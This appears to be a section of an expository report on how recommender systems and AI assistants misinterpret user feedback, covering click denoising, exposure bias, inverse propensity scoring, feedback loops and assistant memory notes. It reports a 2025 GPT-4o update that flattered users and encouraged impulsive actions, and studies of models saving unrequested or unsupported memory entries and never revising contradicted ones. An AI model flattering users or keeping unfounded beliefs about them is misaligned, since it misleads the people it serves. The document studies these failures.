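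1. For each click in the data, the recommender computes ŷ, the probability it would have given to that user choosing that item.
2. It computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction was, as −log ŷ. A click that it gave a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one that it gave 0.1 has a loss of 2.30.
3. It multiplies each loss by a weight, ŷ^β. If β is 0.5, the weights are 0.95 and 0.32, and the losses become 0.10 and 0.73.
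4. It adjusts itself to reduce the total loss, then repeats the process with its new predictions.

The unlikely click still matters more than the likely one, but much less than before. If the behaviour of similar users later raises the prediction, the click regains its weight. A second version of the method drops the clicks with the largest losses, starting with none and gradually dropping more, up to a fixed limit.

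Across three recommenders, the two versions improved accuracy by 2% to 14% on average. But the version that drops clicks removed many good ones along with the bad. In one test on the Amazon data, it discarded nearly half of the false positives and was about twice as precise as discarding purchases at random. Only 7% of those purchases were false positives, so about 85% of what it discarded must have been books the buyers had not rated badly.

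Those losses are unlikely to be spread evenly across items. A recommender has few examples of anyone choosing a rare item, so it predicts even genuine choices of that item poorly. Zeng, Lu and Zhang (2026), in *When Recommendation Denoising Meets Popularity Bias*, proved that if rare items tend to have larger training losses, any method that gives less weight to larger losses shifts influence towards popular items. Suppose popular items receive 80% of clicks and rare ones 20%, a ratio of 4 to 1. If denoising leaves popular clicks with an average weight of 0.9 and rare ones with 0.6, the ratio becomes 6 to 1. In their experiments, denoising often narrowed the range of items a system recommended.

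Zeng and colleagues propose denoising rare items less:

new weight = (1 − s) + s × old weight

Here s is close to 1 for the most popular items and close to 0 for the rarest. If s is 0.1, an unlikely click with an old weight of 0.32 gets a new weight of 0.93. The new method beat the other denoising methods on most measures for two older kinds of recommender. For LightGCN, a recommender that also learns from indirect links between users and items, using no denoising was sometimes best. On the Yelp data, LightGCN's top 50 suggestions contained 12.2% of the items that users went on to like without denoising, 11.4% with the new method and 9.3% with the weighting by Wang and colleagues. Each figure comes from a single run, but 9.3% is well below the other two.

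Comparing each click with the user's own history has a similar weakness. In *Semantics-Aware Denoising*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave less weight to clicks on items whose descriptions didn't resemble what the user had chosen before, such as a fashion item for someone who usually reads about technology. This improved predictions, and a minimum weight of 0.4 worked best. Letting the weight fall to zero made predictions worse, because some unusual clicks were the start of a new interest.

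This kind of filter would be worse than no filter for an assistant with a wrong memory entry. If its notes wrongly list the woman with the lasagne as vegan, her request for a chicken recipe doesn't fit the notes, so the assistant would discount the evidence that could correct them.

### When people don't want what they choose

People often make choices that they would reject on reflection, so even a record free of slips, gifts and clickbait could mislead about what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) modelled a platform that tries to make its users happy but can only observe how much they use it. Users in the model have inconsistent preferences, so what they do in the moment can differ from what they actually want.

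In a much simpler example with invented numbers, a woman opens a video app to watch five videos, each worth 2 points to her. After the fifth she would rather stop, but after that video and each later one, she watches another on impulse with probability p. She loses 1 point for every extra video because she wanted the time for something else. On average she watches p / (1 − p) extra videos.

| Chance of carrying on | Videos per visit | Value to her |
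|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 9 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| 0.90 | 14 | 10 − 9 = 1 |
| 0.95 | 24 | 10 − 19 = −9 |

The platform's figures improve with each change that makes the videos harder to leave, while she gets less out of them. In the last row she would be better off without the app. If she realizes this and deletes it, her viewing falls from its highest point to nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues' model produces the same pattern, with long sessions of little value and users who suddenly go "cold turkey". It also allows for changes that increase both use and happiness, such as better videos. A platform can't tell from usage figures alone which kind of change it has made.

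Milli, Carroll and colleagues looked for this gap on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). Twitter ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would reply, retweet or linger. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had selected and the ten latest from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet, including whether the user wanted to see more like it.

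The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than recent tweets did, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the user's political opponents, by 0.24. This comparison is useful because it accounts for whom people chose to follow. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected, although earlier experiments at Twitter had shown that it kept people on the site for longer.

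But what people say they want isn't a perfect guide either. Milli and colleagues also built a timeline from the tweets that users said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more views that users already agreed with.

Conversations with an assistant are ambiguous in the same way. Someone who sends twenty messages in an evening may be getting excellent help, or may still be trying to get a usable answer.

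### Follow-up messages

Users rarely rate an assistant's answers, so developers look for other signals. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid participants as they read chatbot answers, and used webcams to track their gaze. With these data, a model's accuracy at predicting people's preferences rose from 55% to 64%. Few users would agree to such tracking at home, but the conversation already records what they type next.

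In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 real conversations as positive feedback, negative feedback or neither. Negative feedback included rephrasing a request, pointing out an error and asking for something missing. The conversations came from LMSYS, collected on a site where people compare models, and WildChat, collected from people who shared their chats in exchange for free use of a chatbot.

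| User's message | LMSYS messages with feedback | WildChat messages with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 | 30 of 34 |
| Third | 26 of 32 | 24 of 30 |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 | 26 of 29 |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 | 85 of 86 |

Most of the feedback in users' replies was negative, and praise was rare. But the definition of negative feedback is broad, so a user who asks for a label on the y-axis of a chart counts as dissatisfied, even though they may have been happy with the chart and thought of an improvement. Praise was no more reliable as evidence. Messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users thanked models for answering requests that the models should have refused.

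Developers can turn a follow-up into training in several ways. The method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) works on single words. Imagine a user who asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or no. The model answers with a full sentence, and the user complains. For each word of that answer, the method compares how likely the model is to write it with and without knowledge of the complaint:

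signal = log P(word | request and complaint) − log P(word | request)

Words that the complaint makes less likely, here the unwanted ones after "yes", get a negative signal, so training makes the model less likely to write them next time.

Liu and colleagues took 20,000 conversations with negative feedback from each collection and had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most in the collections, write new answers to the original requests. It wrote one set of answers from the request alone and another after also seeing the first answer and the user's complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on each set. Both tests in the table use an LLM judge. MT-Bench has short questions written by researchers, while WildBench has longer, more detailed requests from real users.

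| Model and source of chats | MT-Bench, without and with feedback | WildBench, without and with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53, 6.68 | 28.7, 24.5 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87, 5.86 | 49.0, 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38, 6.86 | 28.0, 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77, 6.32 | 51.7, 31.8 |

Using the feedback helped in three of four cases on the short questions and hurt in all four on the detailed ones. One reason could be poor data. The program that picked out the conversations found only 36% of the feedback in the hand-labelled set, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback. Liu and colleagues suggest another reason, that training on such answers teaches a model to guess at unspoken wishes when it should follow the request it was given.

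*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. A model trained to give the vegan recipe straight away would learn to serve vegan pasta to people who never asked for it. In the paper, a model used to sort real feedback classified only 47.9% of it as containing something useful that should apply to everyone with the same question. A person who checked 165 of these decisions agreed with 86% of them.

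Don-Yehiya and colleagues still argue that feedback is a useful signal. Working with the 47.9%, they asked models to improve an answer with or without seeing the user's complaint. Gemini 3 Flash resolved the complaint in 89% of cases when shown it and 70% when not. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53% and 26%.

They argue that earlier studies missed this benefit because LLM judges didn't detect it. When only the version written with feedback fixed the problem, a judge that wasn't shown the complaint chose that version 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. The judge used for the WildBench column might also have missed real improvements, which is a reason to doubt those results too.

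The evidence is stronger for errors that the researchers planted themselves. On those, the model that judged whether an answer was fixed agreed well with human checkers (0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with only 0.24 on real conversations. Feedback still helped with the planted errors, raising Gemini's success from 86% to 96%. Even if the result holds, it is about fixing one answer for the person who complained. The vegan pasta is a good fix for that person, but it becomes a problem when a developer trains the model to give it to everyone.

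### Thumbs-up and the agreeable model

A thumbs-up is explicit feedback, so interpreting it takes some of the guesswork away. But it usually records a first reaction, and people react well to warmth and agreement. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model trained to predict when users would give an answer a "love" reaction. Across ten past updates to a chatbot, the predicted and actual rates of these reactions had a correlation of 0.95. Yet the paper warns against using the prediction alone, because it mainly captures positive tone. The high correlation is therefore only weak evidence that the answers were good.

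In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes made at once. The model's training scored its answers using several reward signals, such as whether an answer was correct, safe and well liked, and made high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

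Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably increased sycophancy further because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In some cases, information stored in the model's memory about a user also contributed. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not report an experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

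Before the launch, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with the users and launched the update, then began withdrawing it three days later. Its trials with users rely on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they were likely to favour the same agreeableness that the training had rewarded.

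## What users were never shown: exposure bias and its correction

Even when clicks are sincere, people can react only to what a system shows them, and the resulting error is called exposure bias. If a listener has never clicked on a jazz song, they may dislike jazz, or the service may never have offered them any.

### Exposure and interest

In *Bilateral Self-unbiased Learning from Biased Implicit Feedback*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) set out the usual model, in which a click requires the user both to see an item and to be interested in it:

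P(click) = P(shown) × P(liked if shown)

The first factor is the propensity, the probability that the system showed a given item to a given user. Suppose a listener has a 60% chance of liking a certain song. If the service has a 90% chance of offering it, the chance of a click is 54%. If the service has only a 10% chance of offering it, the chance of a click is 6%. A song that the listener has only a 7% chance of liking also gets a click about 6% of the time if the service has a 90% chance of offering it. Click counts alone can't distinguish a song that the listener would probably like but is rarely offered from one that the listener is often offered and usually rejects.

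The model assumes, as a simplification, that people click on everything they like and nothing else. In practice, people also click because they are shopping for gifts, are curious or are drawn in by clickbait, and correcting for exposure doesn't remove the errors these clicks cause.

### Songs people chose and songs picked at random

To measure the effect of exposure, researchers need reactions to items that neither the user nor the recommender selected. For *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2007), Marlin, Zemel and colleagues collected such reactions from listeners of Yahoo! Music's LaunchCast, an internet radio service that adapted each person's station to their ratings. Over three weeks in 2006, visitors to the study's website each rated ten songs picked at random from a set of 1,000. The researchers compared these ratings with those that 5,400 of the same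 people had already given to songs from the set while using the radio normally.

Ratings of four and five stars were many times rarer among the random songs because the listeners' earlier ratings covered an unusually well-liked selection. The listeners had not become harsher, since when someone rated the same song on both occasions, the two ratings agreed well. Statisticians call data like the earlier ratings "missing not at random", meaning that the chance of a value being missing depends on the value itself.

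The researchers also asked listeners how often they rate a song they hear, for each of five opinions they might have of it. About 65% said their opinion affects whether they rate a song. The table compares the listeners' answers with the estimated chance that the radio's database held a rating, matching the five opinions to the five star levels.

| Opinion of the song | Listeners who say they rate such songs "very often" | Chance that a rating is on record |
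|---|---|---|
| Hate (1 star) | 78% | 1.4% |
| Don't like (2) | 64% | 1.1% |
| Neutral (3) | 37% | 2.7% |
| Like (4) | 73% | 6.3% |
| Love (5) | 94% | 22.5% |

Most listeners said they very often rate songs they hate, yet a five-star rating was sixteen times as likely to appear in LaunchCast's records as a one-star rating. The most likely explanation is that their stations seldom played songs they hated. Chen and colleagues use "selection bias" for the effect of people choosing what to rate, and "exposure bias" for the effect of what they were shown. LaunchCast's records probably contained both biases.

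A model that did not correct for the problem was wrong by 1.21 stars on average when it predicted ratings of the random songs. The error fell to 0.71 when Marlin and colleagues gave a model the chances in the last column, which they had worked out from 400 other listeners' ratings of random songs. A model that adjusted the chances itself using ordinary ratings improved much less, so the correction depended on having a little randomly collected data.

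### Dividing by the propensity

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) corrects a record of clicks by dividing each click by its propensity. The reason follows from the formula for a click:

P(click) / P(shown) = P(liked if shown)

A hypothetical music service has 100 rock songs and 100 jazz songs. It shows a listener each rock song with probability 0.9 and each jazz song with probability 0.1. The listener likes 60 songs in each genre and clicks on every song they like when they are shown it.

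| | Rock | Jazz |
|---|---|---|
| Songs shown | 90 | 10 |
| Clicks | 54 | 6 |
| Propensity | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Clicks divided by propensity | 60 | 60 |
| Effect of one more click on the estimate | 1.1 | 10 |

Going by raw clicks, the listener seems to like rock nine times as much as jazz. After the division, the two genres are equal, as they should be. Each jazz click counts as ten because the service offers, on average, only one in ten of its jazz songs.

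Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, applied this idea to recommenders by comparing a recommendation to a medical treatment. Doctors choose who gets a drug, so the patients who took it are not a fair sample of all patients. The people who watched a film are likewise not a fair sample of all users.

One of their experiments shows how badly a test can mislead without the correction. They filled in the gaps in a set of film ratings, so every rating was known, and then made two flawed predictors. One gave five stars to a number of films that deserved one star, and the other gave five stars to the same number of films that deserved four. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars. The researchers then revealed only 5% of the ratings, with high ratings over-represented as they are in real data. On this sample, the first predictor's error appeared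 to be 0.011 and the second's 0.173. The worse predictor looked much better because the sample contained hardly any of the one-star films. Dividing each error by its propensity recovered the true averages.

The benefit on real data varied. On the LaunchCast songs, training with IPS cut the average squared error for randomly chosen songs from 1.89 to 0.99. In a mock coat shop, where 290 people rated coats they had looked at and coats picked at random, the error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09. The researchers estimated the song propensities using a small sample of random ratings, but had to infer the coat propensities from details such as the shopper's age group and the coat's colour. The datasets differ in other ways too, but again the larger gain came where some random data were available.

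### The price of the correction

The weight that corrects the jazz estimate also magnifies the effect of chance. If the service decides at random whether to offer each song, it won't always show exactly ten jazz songs or get exactly six clicks. Over many repetitions, the jazz estimate averages 60, but a single estimate is typically off by 23, compared with less than 3 for rock.

If the service never offers jazz, IPS can't help, because there are no jazz clicks to divide. The listener might like all the jazz songs or none of them. The proof by Schnabel and colleagues that IPS is correct on average therefore requires every propensity to be above zero.

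Clipping makes the estimates steadier by raising every propensity below a chosen floor to that floor. With a floor of 0.2, a jazz click counts as five clicks instead of ten, so chance affects the estimate half as much, but the average estimate falls to 30. In *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias*, Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues (2024) describe the floor as a trade-off between the two kinds of error. The correction applies in full at a floor of 0 and disappears at a floor of 1.

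Self-normalization adjusts for how many songs the service happened to show. Suppose the service happens to show the listener fourteen jazz songs, and they click on nine. Plain IPS estimates that they like 90 of the 100 jazz songs. The self-normalized estimate divides the weighted clicks by the weighted number of songs shown, which gives 90/140, or about 64 of the 100.

A doubly robust estimate starts from a prediction for every song and uses the clicks to correct it. Suppose a model predicts that the listener likes 50 of 100 jazz songs. That implies five clicks on the ten songs shown, but the listener clicks on six. Because each song had a one in ten chance of being shown, the extra click counts as ten, and the estimate rises to 60. The estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the propensities (the chances of being shown) are right.

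| Method for the jazz songs | Average estimate | Typical distance from that average |
|---|---|---|
| Raw clicks | 6 | 2 |
| Plain IPS | 60 | 23 |
| IPS with a floor of 0.2 | 30 | 12 |
| Self-normalized IPS | 60 | 16 |
| Doubly robust, starting from 50 | 60 | 15 |

The last two methods also need a record of the songs that the listener saw and didn't click on, which many services don't keep.

Raja and Vats (2025), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, used plain and self-normalized IPS to estimate, from the clicks collected by an old recommender, how well a new one would do. They tested both on 1,000 artificial users, who were shown popular items far more often than others. The self-normalized estimates varied less but had a small bias. On real film ratings with simulated exposure, recommenders trained with IPS also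 beat one trained without it. The researchers set the exposure themselves, so they knew the propensities, and this small test confirms that the arithmetic works under that condition. Among the fuller methods, doubly robust estimation and its variants give superior results, according to *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025).

### Finding the propensities

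Real services often have no record of what they showed. *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (2026) addresses this case by estimating propensities from the recorded interactions. Errors in the estimates carry over to the corrected counts. If a jazz song's true propensity is 0.1 but the service estimates 0.2, the corrected count is 30 instead of 60.

A common shortcut is to use an item's popularity as a stand-in for its propensity. But Lee and colleagues point out that popularity misses the exposure the recommender causes. Propensity also depends on users' opinions, as the LaunchCast ratings showed. In simulations by Huang and colleagues, corrections based only on the item or only on the rating worked well when that factor dominated and poorly when the other was also important. Correcting for both was more reliable but needed much more data.

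The surest way to learn propensities is to randomly vary what people see. In a search engine, for instance, the chance that someone notices a result depends on its position. Suppose the engine sometimes swaps the first and fifth results at random, and the same results are clicked in 30% of searches when they are first and 12% when they are fifth. Because the engine swapped them at random, the results are equally relevant in both positions, so people must look at the fifth position 40% as often as the first.

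Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2019) warn in *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* that swapping results to measure position bias can make a search engine substantially worse for its users. Their alternative uses logs from several ranking programs that the search engine has already run, because these programs will often have put the same document in different positions. It gave better propensity estimates than existing methods in a search engine for scientific papers and in Google Drive. The method works only if the programs received similar searches from similar users, as they do when a company assigns users to programs at random.

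Some companies have accepted the drawbacks of randomly varying what users see. *ConAlign* (2026) describes KuaiRand, a dataset for which the video app Kuaishou inserted millions of randomly chosen items into users' ordinary feeds.

### Systems that learn from their own choices

After showing its songs once, the imaginary music service learns from the clicks, 90% of which were on rock. If it fills the next hundred places in proportion to clicks, it again shows 90 rock songs and 10 jazz songs. This imbalance can last indefinitely, although the listener likes both genres equally. If the service favours the leading genre more strongly, for instance by squaring the click counts, the ratio rises from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1. The next hundred songs then include about one jazz song, so the service has almost no chance of detecting its error.

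This is a feedback loop, in which a system trains on reactions to its own earlier choices. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) studied it with 100 simulated users whose tastes never changed. In each round, every user picked one item based on their own taste and how high the item ranked in a list. In one version, the recommenders trained on the users' choices only once. In the other, they retrained every round on choices that their own lists had influenced.

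The researchers measured how alike two users were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. Two people with ten items each and five in common score 5/15, or 0.33. People with similar tastes should make some of the same choices, so the researchers compared these scores with those of users given ideal recommendations based on their true tastes.

When the system learned only once, users became slightly too alike, and the effect then faded. With repeated learning, they grew steadily more alike than ideal recommendations would have made them, but didn't enjoy their choices correspondingly more. Users whose behaviour had moved closest to that of their nearest neighbour tended to get less out of the system.

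*T-RECS* (2021) rebuilt the simulation from its published description, ran it 400 times for each recommender and found a similar pattern. Both versions assume that people's choices depend heavily on an item's place in the list, so their agreement mainly shows that the result doesn't depend on programming details. It doesn't show how strong the loop is for real people.

The usual tests can also fail to reveal the loop. Judging a new recommender by how well it predicts old clicks favours systems that resemble the one that produced those clicks. Chaney and colleagues advise companies to at least log what their recommender was doing alongside what users did. In a preliminary trial, weighting the data to correct for exposure made their simulated users less alike and better off.

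Language models could create a similar loop if developers train them on what users write and users take up ideas from the models. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) describe a mathematical model in which an assistant learns from its users' beliefs and reports a combined view back to them. Each user treats that view as independent evidence, although it partly consists of what they said themselves. It is the same double counting as reading two notes about one lasagne as two pieces of evidence. The group becomes sure of something false if

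n × a × b > 1

where n is the number of users, a is the weight the assistant gives to each user's belief, and b is the weight each user gives to the assistant's. With 100 users, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough. The model leaves out some things that would pull people back towards the truth, such as fact-checking.

The researchers then looked for signs of a loop in a year of real conversations from WildChat. They measured how varied users' ideas were in messages about morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. When they followed individual heavy users and controlled for other influences, all six measures showed a decline, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

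They call this early-stage evidence, which seems right. A new version differs from the old one in many ways, so a change on the day of the switch doesn't show that training on users' earlier messages caused it. The study is also about the range of opinions in a whole population, whereas the bias for a single user is about which options that user gets to see.

### Why reweighting seldom fits an assistant

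If an assistant has answered one user in bullet points a hundred times, and the user keeps coming back and has never objected, that doesn't show that the user prefers bullet points to prose. The propensity of prose, meaning the probability that the assistant would use it, was zero, so the history contains no reaction to prose for any method to reweight.

The same thing happens if the woman with the lasagne picks a restaurant from the Lisbon list. The list had no seafood restaurants, so her choice can't show whether she would have preferred one.

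Users can always ask for something different, so their silence carries some information, but usually very little. They may not know that they can ask for another format, or may not find it worth the trouble. Suppose that half of 1,000 users prefer prose and the other half prefer bullet points, and that one in ten of those who prefer prose says so. The silent users are then 500 who prefer bullet points and 450 who prefer prose, so 47% of them prefer prose, compared with 50% of all users.

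Reweighting needs a propensity for each thing the user might have seen, and for an assistant those options are hard even to define. A developer could record the probability of each word a language model chooses. But if each word of a 200-word answer had a probability of one half, the probability of the whole answer would be below one in 10^60, and dividing a single reaction by a number that small would not give a useful estimate.

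Developers could instead sort answers into groups, such as bullet points and prose, and record how often the assistant uses each. But the groups will also differ in other ways, perhaps in length or friendliness, so a thumbs-up doesn't show which quality the user liked. The propensities also change whenever the assistant saves a new memory entry, because the entry affects what it writes next. One person also rarely gives enough reactions to average out the random variation that large weights magnify.

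Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) is more practical when an assistant chooses from a short list of options. It might pick one of three fixed formats, or select restaurants from a database and log the probability of choosing each one. In those cases the assistant is acting as a recommender, so the correction works as it does for songs.

### Logging, varying and comparing answers

Assistants can easily adopt the recommender-system practice of recording what users were offered. A memory entry such as "prefers bullet points" would be much less misleading if it included "has never seen prose". Logging doesn't make any answer worse, though it means storing more data about the user. It also can't supply missing evidence, only show that it is missing.

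To fill the gap, an assistant has to vary its answers somewhat. Where bullet points and prose would both work, it could use prose one time in ten. Over fifty such answers, the user would see prose five times, which is enough to reveal a strong preference but not a slight one. If the user does prefer bullet points, five answers will suit them a little less. Variation within an answer can inconvenience the user even less. If one restaurant in a list of six serves seafood, a real vegan has one extra line to read, and a user wrongly assumed to be vegan has a chance to choose it.

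Suggesting that restaurant would be a mistake if the user had said they were vegan, and nobody should test an allergy this way. Random variation makes sense only when the assistant is guessing and every version would be acceptable. It is also unclear how much the variation would inconvenience users, because the warning from Agarwal and colleagues is about search results. A change of format might matter less than a badly placed result, or more to someone who pastes every answer into the same report.

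Developers already have some variation in what users see, because they release new models and test different versions on different users. As with the old ranking programs, they could compare how people reacted to each version without making anyone's answers worse on purpose. They would mainly learn what users prefer in general, which would give an assistant better base rates, but they would learn little about a particular person who has only ever seen bullet points.

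A side-by-side choice removes exposure bias between two answers, because the user sees both. The developer still has to vary which one comes first, since people may favour an answer because of its position. The user also has to read two answers to get one, and may pick on a first impression, as with a thumbs-up. The choice doesn't show what the user thinks of options that neither answer included. If the assistant wrote two lists of Lisbon restaurants from the same note saying "User is vegan", both would leave out the seafood restaurants, and choosing between them wouldn't correct the note.

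## How guesses are stored as memories and seldom revised

A mistaken guess can do more damage once an assistant saves it. The note "User is vegan" can affect answers for months after the message about lasagne that prompted it, and the assistant normally uses the note without rereading that message.

### From a chat to a note and back

ChatGPT uses a tool called "bio" to add, change and delete saved memories. It calls the tool when a user asks it to remember something, or when a remark seems likely to be useful later. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* examined only conversations that led to at least one memory entry, and in those, about one user message in eleven triggered a save.

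The model then writes a short note, often a single sentence. When the user comes back, the software copies some or all of the notes into the prompt. Some systems choose which notes to copy by searching for those that resemble the new request.

Developers compress conversations because full histories are long and expensive to process, but compression loses information. In *HabitusMem*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a memory system whose notes had a median length of about 500 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with about 32,000 for the full histories. On 5,000 multiple-choice questions about what would suit a user, one model got 57% right with the full history and 54% with HabitusMem's notes. Its scores with five other memory systems ranged from 42% to 49%, and some were no better than the 45% it got with no memory.

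Newer systems also work in the background. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) describes OpenAI's 2026 "dreaming" update, which combines material from many conversations into one picture of the user. Notes can also move between companies. In March 2026, Google launched a tool for importing memories from other assistants into Gemini. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) objects that such a log contains more of a system's interpretations of what users meant than of what they said. A user may therefore import a false note into an assistant that has no record of the original conversation.

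### What one remark can lose

Suppose the woman originally wrote, "I think my friend Ana is vegan this month, and she's coming on Saturday. Can you give me a lasagne recipe?" The table shows what happens as the note gets shorter.

| Note | What has gone | What the assistant may do later |
|---|---|---|
| In March, the user thought her friend Ana was vegan that month | Nothing important | Ask about Ana's diet before planning another meal for her |
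| In March, the user's friend Ana was vegan | The hedge | Treat Ana's diet that month as certain |
| The user's friend Ana is vegan | The date | Plan a vegan Christmas dinner for Ana |
| User is vegan | The person | Leave seafood restaurants out of the Lisbon list |

Zaman and Hoque found real memory entries that no longer had dates. One recorded that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough" and a low fever in the evenings, which months later would look like a chronic illness. (They altered identifying details in their examples.) They argue that ChatGPT's memory turns passing symptoms into lasting traits, but they don't report how often this happens. Symptoms were the main disclosure in 16% of conversations containing health information but only 4% of memory entries containing it, so most passing complaints may never reach memory.

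### What ChatGPT saved about real people

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* examined 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from data donated by 80 people and found that users hadn't asked for 96% of them. About 52% of the entries contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure in career decisions. That category is broader than it sounds because it includes desires, which cover ordinary preferences and goals as well as deep wishes. Desires appeared in 73% of the psychological entries.

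In a larger study, Zaman and Hoque found almost the same share of unrequested memories. They examined 7,051 memory updates from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and ChatGPT had made 95.4% of them without being told to. Both studies identified requests by looking for phrases such as "remember this" in the user's message, so they would have missed requests in unusual wording, but these could hardly account for figures this high. Both studies cover the older saved-memory system, and the proportions may differ for notes that ChatGPT now writes in the background.

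An unrequested note can still be accurate. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* reports that 84% of the entries were directly grounded in what users had said, but this figure is really an average word overlap:

overlap = words of the entry that also appear in the user's history / all words of the entry

By this measure, even "User is vegan" scores high. The message about Ana contains "is" and "vegan", two of the note's three words. The history used for the 84% figure also includes earlier memory entries, and any of these that begins with "User" would supply the third word and make the score perfect. When the researchers compared each entry only with the message that triggered it, the average overlap was 47%.

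Better evidence comes from an LLM judge that rated how well each entry followed from the history. It classed 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as having weak or no support. Two people who checked a sample of 50 mostly agreed with its ratings. One weakly supported entry was "User likes Nirvana", which ChatGPT had saved after someone asked for bands like Nirvana. The 9% may be too high because the judge had no access to files that users had uploaded. It may also be too low because the judge had access to earlier entries, so a guess that ChatGPT had already saved could be counted as something the user had said.

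These results are compatible with the 41.6% over-inference rate that Sun and colleagues found in MirageBench, because that rate comes from requests that require claims about the user. A letter of recommendation needs a page of such claims, but a model doesn't have to save a note. The nearest equivalent among ChatGPT's memory entries is the 9% with weak or no support.

Still, 9% of 2,050 is about 185 entries, or nearly three for each of the 65 people who had any. An unsupported note can have wider effects than an unsupported claim in a letter, because the note can go into every later prompt.

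### Eight rounds of notes

Sun and colleagues also ran a small pilot to see how notes build up. Each of the twelve models in MirageBench started with three remarks from an invented user and received a new message in each of eight rounds. After every message, it updated a memory divided into lists of observations, preferences, personality traits, demographics and predictions. The table gives the results for six of the models.

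| Model | Inferred attributes after round 1 | After round 8 | Removed per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18.5 | 125 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.5 | 104.5 | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 50.5 | 16% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.5 | 27 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.5 | 23.5 | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.5 | 15 | 82% |

Nine of the twelve models added about 5 to 15 inferred attributes per round. At GPT-5.5's removal rate, 97% of its first-round guesses would remain in memory after round eight. Qwen3-8B and GPT-5.4 nano had the opposite problem. They replaced most of their notes every round, so they would also lose correct ones.

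The researchers found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because a later message contradicted it. In round two, GPT-5.5 noted that one user had an "urban professional lifestyle". It kept the note after the user described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun" in round seven. (The two are not strictly incompatible, as the user might have been to big cities for work.)

The pilot used only two personas, so the exact numbers mean little. Under its prompt, models could remove an earlier entry only if the new message directly contradicted it, which helps explain why the lists grew so fast. That rule doesn't explain why no model withdrew a contradicted inference, but the two short series of messages may have contained few real contradictions.

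### Changes that users don't announce

People often mention a new job, a move or a diagnosis without saying that an old preference has lapsed, so the assistant has to infer it. Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026) describes a late-2026 study that tested nine models on this with 27,720 items. The models almost perfectly followed changes that users stated outright, but when a change was only implied by a life event, they were right 2.2% to 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.3% for people. On strictly unambiguous items, people scored 90.0% and the models 2.2%.

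The models did worse than chance, probably because they kept choosing the old preference. The length of the conversation was not the cause, and letting the models reason for longer did not solve the problem. Some models correctly worked out what the event meant for the user, but were no more likely to act on it than models that hadn't.

When the researchers presented the exchange as an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation, accuracy rose by 52 points. The models may have treated a user's first statement in an evaluation as a rule to follow. If so, the lowest scores exaggerate how badly assistants do in everyday use. But the conversational framing also led to the opposite error, in which models overrode preferences that users had stated explicitly.

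Barlark is a blog written by a language model, and its summary leaves out the names of the nine models, the number of people tested and the wording of the items. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test whose results are easier to examine. It has six months of generated conversations for each of 360 simulated users. One user likes Socratic discussion but prefers direct frameworks after becoming a chief executive, and never says that this preference has changed. Each question offers five replies, and if the preference has changed, one of the wrong replies fits the old preference.

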